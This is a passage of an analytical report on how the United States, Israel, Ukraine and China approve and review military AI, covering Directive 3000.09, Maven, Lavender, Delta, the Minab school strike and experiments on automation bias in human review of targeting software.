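Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires two senior reviews of a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. They must approve it again before it goes to units, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

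Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews. The most important are semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. An example is a missile that homes in on a tank after a gunner has chosen it. Supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles are also exempt. The directive does not apply at all to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons.

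Neither of the two American starting points needed this approval. The engine model for H-60 helicopters is plainly not a weapon. Maven isn't one under these rules either, because it proposes targets and ways to attack them, and a person then orders the strike. US Army rules define a weapon roughly as something intended to injure people or to damage or disable property, so a list of targets doesn't count as one, even if it leads to many strikes.

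The directive's narrow scope is sensible, because if it covered everything a targeting cell uses, three busy Pentagon officials would have to review even weather forecasts. But the narrow scope also means that Maven does not need the review that a single self-targeting drone would.

Even for weapons, the central standard is vague. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls this policy "loose by design", since much depends on what each official considers appropriate.

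### Principles and tests for everything else

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI do cover maintenance tools and target lists. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020 for both combat and non-combat uses. They require AI to be:

- *responsible*: people exercise judgment and remain answerable for its use;
- *equitable*: developers take steps to reduce unintended bias;
- *traceable*: staff understand the technology, and its methods and data can be audited;
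- *reliable*: it has defined uses and passes tests for them;
- *governable*: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch it off.

A 2021 memo turned these into six tenets, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has since asked officials on ten AI projects how far they follow the tenets. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most projects had taken at least first steps toward following them. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once in use.

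These results cover ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. The tenets are in a memo, "not a department instruction", according to Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review. The Pentagon's responsible AI division, which helps teach the guidelines, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The tenets apply to the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but a project team can fall short of them and still be allowed to proceed.

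Testing has a firmer basis because a US statute requires field tests of weapons and equipment under realistic combat conditions. The process can be slow. Steckler describes an uncrewed Navy helicopter, the Fire Scout, that first flew a year after the contract but needed six more years of development and assessment before the Navy could use it. Switchblade drones, by contrast, went through limited initial testing, and Russian jamming in Ukraine then exposed their weaknesses.

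### What Washington changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of the central office that oversees its testing by nearly 74 per cent and the office's budget by 80 per cent, though the law still required the tests. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive internal requirements, including some on testing, unless a statute imposes them.

President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), and told officials to review it every year after that. The new version has to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thought the update could bring a major change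 in policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline was 3 September, but no news report of a new directive had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update quietly.

The same memorandum revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It was a rare American rule that covered targeting software based on its function, whether or not the software was a weapon.

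In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a new version of the military's targeting manual, which it did not publish. Bloomberg reporters read it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. A new chapter predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and that clear ethical guidelines are needed, but it does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the chapter can both be accurate because the chapter is about future systems.

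Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on countering drones, the amount of review a system gets depends on whether it is classified as a weapon. Lawyers should generally review a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, which makes refusing more work. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

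Who does the testing may also change. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. A Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command's specialists would probably understand these machines better than a central office that has lost most of its staff, but they would also be testing systems that their own command wanted to field.

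### Israel: lawyers for the targets, little on the tools

Israel has no published equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Lawyers from the Military Advocate General's Corps advise on new weapons and on operations, and the procedure for the target bank required a military lawyer to approve each entry. It is not publicly known whether lawyers reviewed Gospel or Lavender as systems before the IDF used them.

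The IDF's description of Lavender suggests why the military might have thought this unnecessary. In a statement to reporters in April 2024, the IDF said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and that such tools only assisted analysts. On this account, Lavender is not a weapon, so the legal check should come later, when an officer proposes to attack a particular person.

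This position has some merit, because a lawyer looking at one target can ask who is in the building and what the attack would achieve, which nobody can know when the software is first installed. But the lawyer cannot tell from a single file how often the software is wrong. If one in ten of the people it flags has no link to an armed group, each of those people's files may still look plausible, and only a test of the whole system would reveal the error rate.

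The IDF tested Lavender before using it widely, according to +972 Magazine's April 2024 investigation. Intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had flagged, found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time, and received authorisation for sweeping use about two weeks into the war. The IDF disputes the magazine's description of the system. If the account is accurate, Israel did have an approval step before large-scale use, but intelligence officers were approving an intelligence tool, and they accepted about 100 errors for every 1,000 people flagged. The sample also tested affiliation, which does not establish whether the law permits an attack, since an armed group may have cooks, clerks and civil servants.

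Israel began using military AI in the part of the military with the fewest public rules. If the IDF had started with autonomous drones, its weapons lawyers would have had a clearer reason to examine the software itself.

### Ukraine: approval in weeks, paperwork afterwards

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. Steckler reports that it can now take as little as two weeks. CSIS describes a defence ministry programme from 2023 that aims to bring weapons and equipment more broadly into use in about 45 days instead of more than two years. The ministry can also clear a drone for wartime use without the full state trials that normally come before formal adoption.

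The drones' low price makes this easier to defend. A unit that receives a bad one loses a few hundred dollars and tries another. "We do not care about this at all," a soldier told Steckler about the risk of failure. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Stopping use after a failure works when soldiers can see the failure, so it is a better safeguard for airframes and batteries than for the kind of AI with which Ukraine began. Soldiers will notice a drone that falls out of the sky, but a detection model that marks a farmer's tractor as a military vehicle may appear to be working perfectly, and they could go on using it for months.

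Formal approval often came after the software was already in use. Soldiers were using Delta well before the cabinet introduced it, and years before an order gave it a legal framework for wide use. Delta underwent a security audit in 2024, but such audits look for ways an enemy could break in, and a system can pass one while misidentifying vehicles. The armed forces' new branch for uncrewed systems was still testing its written doctrine in late 2024, when more than 170 models were already in use at the front.

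Civilian AI rules do not cover Ukraine's military systems. CSIS reports that Ukraine's digital ministry, which is responsible for AI policy, does not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence. The ministry favours voluntary codes and guidance for businesses outside the defence sector, so they too face few binding rules for now. Ukraine's hope of joining the European Union is unlikely to change the rules for its armed forces, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

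Article 36 still applies, since it has no exception for a state under invasion. Ukraine has published little about how it fits a legal review into an approval that may take two weeks. Two weeks may be enough for a drone that resembles one already in service. Software that changes every few days during fighting is harder to review, because the version in use may be one that nobody has reviewed.

### China: public principles and private approvals

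China has set out its views on military AI mainly at the United Nations. In a December 2021 position paper, it asked states to keep weapons under human control, ensure that people can stop them at any time, and treat humans as ultimately responsible. It also called for regulation that varies by kind of system and for limits on the military use of AI data. These recommendations extend well beyond autonomous weapons. If the PLA follows them, a model that nominates targets should face stricter checks than one that forecasts fuel use. The paper did not describe any Chinese procedure for setting those checks.

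A second paper, from July 2022, dealt only with autonomous weapons and divided them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. China listed five features of an unacceptable weapon:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

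Most outside analysts think a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, which almost no weapon would. For example, a drone might search a valley, choose a lorry and attack it after losing its radio link. It can kill, it acts without human control and nobody can call it back. But it would not count as unacceptable, because it attacks only lorries and does not teach itself new abilities. An army would hardly want a weapon with all five features, since it might attack the army's own troops. China described the list as open to additions, so it could tighten the definition later, but in its current form the paper would prohibit little that the PLA is known to be seeking.

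China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, and Party committees and political commissars operate throughout the PLA's units. Party leaders could stop any AI project they distrusted, and their concern for political control may make them wary of weapons that act on their own. The same concern could also lead them to favour software that makes them less dependent on individual officers. In either case, no official outside the chain of command has to approve anything.

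Regulations that took effect in February 2022 govern how the PLA tests its equipment, but China has not published a test standard for AI or an account of how it carries out Article 36 reviews. Chinese specialists have complained that such standards were missing, and the PLA may have since adopted some in secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether a maintenance tool and a target-recognition model go through different approvals, so they cannot tell whether it would have mattered which one the PLA started with.

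### The political declaration and the summits

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, comes closer than Article 36 to covering all these tools. It expressly counts decision-support systems, the fusion of intelligence data and even payroll software as "military AI capabilities". States that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and to test systems for clearly defined purposes. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that it also calls for data sources and design methods that a military's own staff can audit.

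The declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors. Ukraine supports it, and CSIS found in 2024 that it was the only initiative on regulating AI that the Ukrainian defence ministry was taking part in. China has not endorsed it.

Support for a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has weakened. The United States and China signed the closing statement of the first summit, in 2023, while Israel attended but did not sign. At the most recent summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document. Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Grantland and colleagues link the American refusal to the Trump administration's view that too many international efforts on AI promote burdensome regulation.

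Binding rules seem no closer than before. In UN negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026, American and Russian delegates had several safeguards removed from the draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which summarises a Washington Post report. One safeguard would have required a person to verify AI-selected targets before a strike, and others would have required the systems to work predictably and reliably. Even with these safeguards, the draft was about autonomous weapons, so it might not have applied to software such as Maven or Gospel, where a person formally makes the choice.

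### A lorry tracker that changes sides

Suppose a logistics unit builds a model to find its own supply lorries in camera and drone video, so that depots know when a convoy will arrive. An intelligence unit then borrows the model to look for enemy lorries, and later the same model goes into an attack drone.

The danger begins when the intelligence unit borrows the model, even though its code is unchanged. Nearly every lorry on the road to a depot belongs to the army, so detecting a lorry there is almost the same as detecting a military one. But perhaps only 5 in 100 lorries on a road behind enemy lines are military, and the rest carry food or furniture. Even if the model identified all 100 as lorries, as accurately as in its original tests, 95 of its alerts would point to civilians.

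| Use of the model | United States | Israel | Ukraine | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the army's own lorries | Software security approval | No published rule | Security checks, if it joins Delta | Equipment tests; details unknown |
| Finding enemy lorries for analysts and commanders | No new approval clearly required | None known for the tool; a lawyer for entries in the target bank | None known | Unknown |
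| Guiding a drone to a lorry the pilot chose | Legal review, but no senior review | Advice from military lawyers | Short weapons approval and Article 36 review | Equipment tests and Article 36 review |
| Choosing a lorry to attack by itself | Legal review and two senior reviews | Advice from military lawyers | Short weapons approval and Article 36 review | Equipment tests and Article 36 review |

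In the United States, the borrowing would be easy. Pentagon software rules in force since 8 September 2026 make reuse the default and direct offices to share custom code across the department, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Some classified and national security software is exempt. Reviewers have to check code for security holes, safety problems and bugs, and the tracker has none of these. A new network or source of video might require another security approval. The ethical principles would also call for a test on enemy roads, but the GAO's findings suggest that a team might not do that test.

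An Israeli analyst could start using the tracker without any known approval of the software. If a lorry's location went into the target bank under the published procedure, she would need a second source and a lawyer's consent. Those checks could reveal that the lorry was actually a furniture van. But the process is poorly suited to a moving lorry, which may be gone before the review begins.

Ukraine would probably be the fastest to move a model from detection to weapon guidance. It already lets approved drone companies train their software on military footage, which makes the move possible. Its first clear approval would come when the model was put into a weapon. China's 2021 position paper seems to favour a new check when data from supply work is used for attacks, but no public Chinese rule requires one. Article 36 would bind both countries earlier only if their lawyers regarded the detection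 software as a new means or method of warfare.

The Pentagon does, however, have a rule for counter-drone weapons that ties each safety review to a particular use. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* sets out the September memo's terms. Once a weapon has passed a safety review, the services may not review it again for the same use unless an important change to it has created a new danger. Switching from tracking friendly lorries to tracking enemy ones is a new use by any reasonable reading, so an earlier approval would no longer be enough under that rule. But the rule does not cover the lorry tracker, because it is not a counter-drone weapon.

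## How much can human review catch once the system is in use?

A false alarm in predictive maintenance usually leads to an unnecessary inspection. If the engine model for the H-60 helicopter wrongly predicts a failure, a mechanic spends an afternoon opening the engine and finds nothing wrong. If the model misses a real fault, the engine may fail in flight, which is far worse but also reveals the error. Either way, people find out whether the prediction was right. The exception is a part that a mechanic replaces early and throws away, since nobody learns how much longer it would have lasted.

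Targeting software gives its users much less to learn from. Suppose it marks a civil defence worker as a fighter and an aircraft bombs his house. Probably no one will go back to his file to check whether he belonged to an armed group, and the army may count him as a dead militant. A real fighter whom the software missed is more likely to be discovered, because he may attack someone. The system's operators will therefore tend to hear more often about fighters it missed than about civilians it wrongly marked. With so little correction afterwards, catching mistakes depends mostly on whoever reviews the target before the strike.

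### How Lavender reportedly scored people

The most detailed account of such reviews concerns Lavender, the Israeli database of suspected militants. For *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting.

According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what known members had in common from records the army supplied, then searched for the same characteristics in everyone else. Yossi Sariel's book, which describes a very similar machine, gives as examples being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few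 months.

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the method was probably "positive unlabeled learning", based on a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200. Most image-recognition models learn from both pictures that contain an object, such as a lorry, and pictures that don't. With this method, the model learns what a militant's records look like from a set of confirmed militants and a much larger set of people nobody has checked, without any confirmed civilians. A rescue worker who phones the police and hospitals after every air strike may then look suspicious, because some militants phone the same people.

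Abraham's sources said Lavender made errors of this sort, sometimes marking police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people whose phone had once belonged to one. A source who had worked with the team that trained the software said the training data for "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers. If so, some of these errors came from the training data and not from the model, which was matching people to the examples it had been given.

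Someone has to set a threshold to turn scores into a target list. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people "at its peak", but that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. On days when targets ran short, he said, the army attacked people with lower scores.

About two weeks into the war, after the sample check found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, the army reportedly approved its sweeping use. After that, the sources said, officers were to treat a marked name almost as an order and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it. For junior suspects, the only remaining identity check was to make sure the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he could do this by listening to a voice. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added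 value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Another program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the marked people and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have gone home. The air force could then bomb the house. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect.

### The denial, and attempts to reconcile the accounts

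The IDF rejects this account. It told the Guardian, which had also published Abraham's findings, that it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that connects existing intelligence about operatives. Under the procedure it describes, a trained analyst must examine the evidence independently and may not treat a person's presence in the database as sufficient proof. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Each strike also needs its own assessment of the likely harm to civilians, so a fixed allowance for civilian harm across a whole class of suspects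 would break the rules.

As with Gospel, the accounts may differ partly because one describes the rules and the other describes practice. Both could be accurate if units relaxed or ignored the procedures. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two accounts, notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

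The 20 seconds also covered only one stage. B. said that a strike still depended on an examination of collateral damage, and someone had to locate the man and choose a bomb. An IDF spokesman could therefore truthfully say that a strike involved several people and several decisions. But according to Abraham's sources, the people handling the later steps worked out where the man was and how many others would die with him, and did not recheck whether he was a militant.

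*What is Human in Judgment?* is more sceptical of the original report. It concludes in a footnote that the claim about operators having only seconds "was likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The footnote relies on a single press report from 2024. This explanation places responsibility on the commanders who set the rules rather than on a hurried operator, which seems right. But the checks may still have been short, because a commander who has accepted a 10 per cent error rate has little reason to require longer ones.

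One part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk by Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200. Describing a tool that finds people similar to known suspects, he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Such a tool predicts whether someone is a militant. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The denial might be literally true of the Lavender database if a different program calculated the scores, but that would make little difference to people with high scores.

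Nobody outside the military has been able to settle the matter. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. The reported sweeping approval is better supported than the 20-second figure, because several of Abraham's sources described the approval, while the figure comes mainly from one of them, B.

### Twenty seconds or an hour

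If the officers' figures are right, Lavender marked 37,000 people with an error rate of 10 per cent, so 3,700 of them were not militants. A review of the list could have caught up to that many errors.

That number is uncertain. If the army's sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could be about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent because of sampling error alone, which is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The sample also tested the software at only one threshold. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, so the error rate among the added names would probably be higher.

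Even a fairly accurate model could produce 3,700 errors. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so the software would only need to mark one civilian in 600 wrongly, while being right about the other 99.8 per cent.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | With 100 reviewers working 10 hours a day | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 206 hours | About 2 hours | Whether the voice on the phone is a man's |
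| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 37 days | Recent messages, a second source, who uses the phone now, whether two people share the name |

The 20-second check for a male voice would catch women the software had marked. Even if women made up half of the 3,700 wrong names and the reviewers found every one, 1,850 men would remain. The real number would probably be higher, because B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from operatives who had given their phone to a son, an older brother or another man, who would pass the check.

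A reviewer with an hour could find many of these errors. She could listen to several calls and notice that the speaker talks about school, or that the phone moved to another part of the city the same week its owner's contacts changed. She could also look for an informant's report that names him. This would resemble the older procedure for the target bank, which required two independent sources.

Even an hour of review would not catch every mistake. Two sources are not independent if both trace back to the same phone, and the reviewer cannot know who will be in the house on the night of the strike. Intercepted calls may not show whether a man left Hamas a year ago. They also cannot settle whether someone who helps the group without pay counts as a member, which one of Abraham's sources called "a vague boundary". Lawyers and commanders have to decide that before the software is trained.

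The last row of the table also weakens the argument that there was no time for a longer review. The short review seems to have been at least partly a choice. The targeting directorate alone had hundreds of officers and soldiers, and a hundred reviewers could have spent an hour on every name during the war's first phase, which lasted about six weeks, until the truce of late November 2023. The army would have had to take them off other work and bomb more slowly, and some files would have needed a second look because people in Gaza were constantly changing phones. Another source who defended the reliance on Lavender said that for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

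### Why agreeing is the easy error

If a reviewer gets 1,000 names, of which 900 are right, and approves them all, he makes 900 correct decisions. A more careful colleague catches half of the 100 wrong names but mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the right ones, or 45 people, so she makes 905 correct decisions. She has halved the number of people wrongly exposed to attack, but a supervisor who looks at her accuracy will see almost no improvement, and one who counts targets will see that she approved 95 fewer than he did and took far longer.

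According to B., superiors counted targets and pressed for more. "They really shouted at us," he said. A reviewer who rejects a name needs a reason that will satisfy such a superior, but approving one requires no reason. If the rejected man later fires a rocket, his file will show who cleared him, whereas probably nobody will reopen the file of a shopkeeper who was wrongly approved as a target.

The people in Abraham's account sometimes took the initiative. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system without a decision from anyone senior. Software may have proposed the names, but he put those people in danger because he wanted to keep up the pace of attacks.

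Everyone in B.'s unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He has a fair point that human judgment is not always the safeguard. But a grieving officer's bias towards approval is a reason to require evidence from both him and the software, and the reported procedure did not require it from either.

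A further problem, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, is that software sorting information for commanders can narrow their options before they know a choice has been made. An officer who sees five possible targets may pick the wrong one because the computer ranked it first, but he can still consider the other four. If the software has already discarded those four, he cannot consider them, however diligent he is.

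### What experiments have found

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice *automation bias*. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

*What is Human in Judgment?* tested both on future officers. In May 2025, the researchers invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take a survey, and 236 completed it. The cadets were taking a compulsory international relations course and earned a small amount of extra credit. Each cadet identified a target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. This let the researchers measure how much the advice changed people's answers and whether its source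 mattered. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries.

The cadets were less prone to distorted judgment than the civilians and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. The authors think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. Another possible reason is that the cadets who responded, fewer than half of those invited, were the more conscientious ones.

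A second experiment, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found no automation bias (Shereshevsky 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, particularly if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026) reproduces the abstract of what seems to be the same study. The abstract concludes that trust in military AI varies with a person's predispositions, the apparent stakes and the information on the screen.

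These results challenge the common assumption that people defer to targeting software. Shereshevsky complains that lawyers and ethicists have repeated this assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He also cautions that his is a single study with clear limitations.

But the experiments differed from the work B. described. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, nobody shouted at the cadets for more targets, and they had not spent weeks using software that was right nine times out of ten. That last difference may matter most. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who starts out suspicious may stop checking after a month without an obvious mistake. B.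 said this happened to his colleagues, who at first checked Lavender's output for errors and later checked only that the target was a man.

A better experiment would give trained officers several hundred recommendations over several days, a known share of them wrong, and vary the time limit and the pressure to approve. It would also tell only some of the officers when they had made a mistake. The results would show how much of the problem comes from people's attitude to machines and how much from their working conditions.

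Distrusting a system can also be dangerous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Shereshevsky thinks over-reliance on the software is a smaller risk than the number of lawful targets it lets armies strike. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and in the past armies left many alone, sometimes out of restraint and sometimes because they had too few analysts to find them. Software that generates 50 targets a day, where people once found 100 a year, removes the limit set by the number of analysts. Even if reviewers caught every illegal target, strikes on the rest could cause far more destruction than before. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar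 Yuval Shany have suggested limiting strikes that rely on such software to high-value targets, or presuming the strikes illegal if civilian deaths would exceed a fixed number. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" is hard to define, and he does not know whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The commander of US forces in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered an investigation, which began in March. The Pentagon has not released its report. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on officials involved in the investigation who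 spoke anonymously.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and American target data still listed it as part of the base. But the school had walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

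The outdated entry was fed into Maven Smart System with the other potential targets and became one of its recommendations for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. The officials said some of the command's personnel relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its product was at fault.

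Palantir may well be right about the product. Military Times reported that former military officials had told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had supplied the stale data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company but had no inside knowledge, similarly thought the missiles had gone exactly where someone had sent them. Maven's reported accuracy of about 60 per cent in recognising objects is probably irrelevant, because the reported failure was an old database entry, not a misread picture.

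Even so, the software seems to have affected how people did their jobs. In a paper process, someone had to assemble each target's file by hand and might have looked at a recent photograph. If the investigators' account is right, staff assumed that the software had done an equivalent check, which its maker says it was never meant to do. This is a form of automation bias in which people overlook a danger because no warning appears. It differs from the failure in the experiments, where participants received explicit advice and could weigh it.

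Human review had a better chance of working at Minab than on most of the names Lavender produced, because the building would not move and a reviewer could recognise a football pitch without secret intelligence. Spending an hour on each of the first day's targets would have taken about 1,000 hours, or ten days' work for ten people. The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalise targets. But the school had been visible in satellite images for years.

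The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm, the people most likely to check the site, by roughly 90 per cent. The team at Cooper's command went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Such a review was not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

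On 11 March, less than two weeks after the strike, Cooper wrote in a post that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). That may be true of Minab, but human approval of the strike did not protect the school. The UN mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

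Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Cooper's command has tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence. An automatic comparison of old records with new satellite images could have caught the Minab error. But some staff wrongly assumed that Maven was already checking the data, and now that it does some checking, they may look even less closely for errors it misses.

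All of this is provisional while the report is secret. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* attributes similar findings to Bloomberg News, so it may not be independent confirmation. As of 22 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to Легалов and Барышников.

### Ukraine's video evidence

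A Ukrainian operator reviewing an alert in Delta can usually see the object, which is better evidence than a score. Twenty seconds may be enough to tell a tank from a tractor on live video, but not to establish much from a phone record. She can also label a blurred shape "unknown" and so report it without guessing what it is.

The number of alerts also looks manageable. At the September 2024 rate of about 12,000 detections a week, reviewing each for 20 seconds would take about 67 hours, spread over many command posts. If the ministry's later 70 per cent accuracy figure means that three alerts in ten are false, reviewers would have to reject about 3,600 a week. Operators who see that many false alerts are unlikely to think the software is infallible, so they may stay more watchful than Lavender's users were.

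A reviewer cannot always identify a target from video. A good decoy looks like a howitzer, and a civilian lorry looks the same whether it carries flour or shells. Reviewing alerts also won't reveal equipment that the software misses, so someone still has to watch the video itself. Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets, because the rest are under camouflage.

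Ukraine verifies hits through Delta, which gives it more feedback than Israel or the United States is known to collect routinely on AI-assisted strikes. But this feedback mostly shows whether the drone hit its target, while a reviewer before the strike has to judge what the target is. Footage of a burning vehicle proves that the drone hit it, but may not prove that the vehicle was Russian or that it wasn't a decoy.

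Units earn points for verified hits. This probably improves the evidence, because crews have to record a strike to earn the points and can't simply invent one. But the points also give crews a reason to bias their reports. If a howitzer earns more than a car, a crew gains by calling a doubtful shape a howitzer. If two crews hit the same vehicle, both gain by claiming it. Crews may also prefer targets that are easy to film clearly over more important ones that are hard to film, such as the entrance to a dugout.

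How far any of this happens is unknown. The ministry's totals include verified hits but not the claims that checkers refused or later reversed. A sudden rise in refusals would be a useful warning that the points were distorting reports. It would also help if crews could report that a target had turned out to be a decoy without being penalized, since those examples are the most useful for training the software.

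### China's untested promise

China's 2021 position paper calls for human control of weapons but does not specify how long an officer should spend on a recommendation, what evidence he should see or whether he can refuse it without harming his career. Without published guidance from the Chinese military, outsiders cannot compare its practice with a written rule, as they can at least try to for Israel.

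There is also no Chinese equivalent of Gaza or Minab to investigate, because China's last war came long before its military had any such software. Exercises can show whether officers follow a procedure, but officers in an exercise know that nobody will die if they approve the wrong target.

The West Point results don't show how Chinese officers would respond to AI advice. The nine-country survey behind the comparison group included urban adults in China, but they were civilians, and the West Point study credits the cadets' better judgment partly to American military training. Chinese officers might respond quite differently, especially if the software is meant to make up for their perceived weaknesses. China's military could find out by running the same 12-minute survey at one of its own academies.

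## Who outside the military can check these systems?

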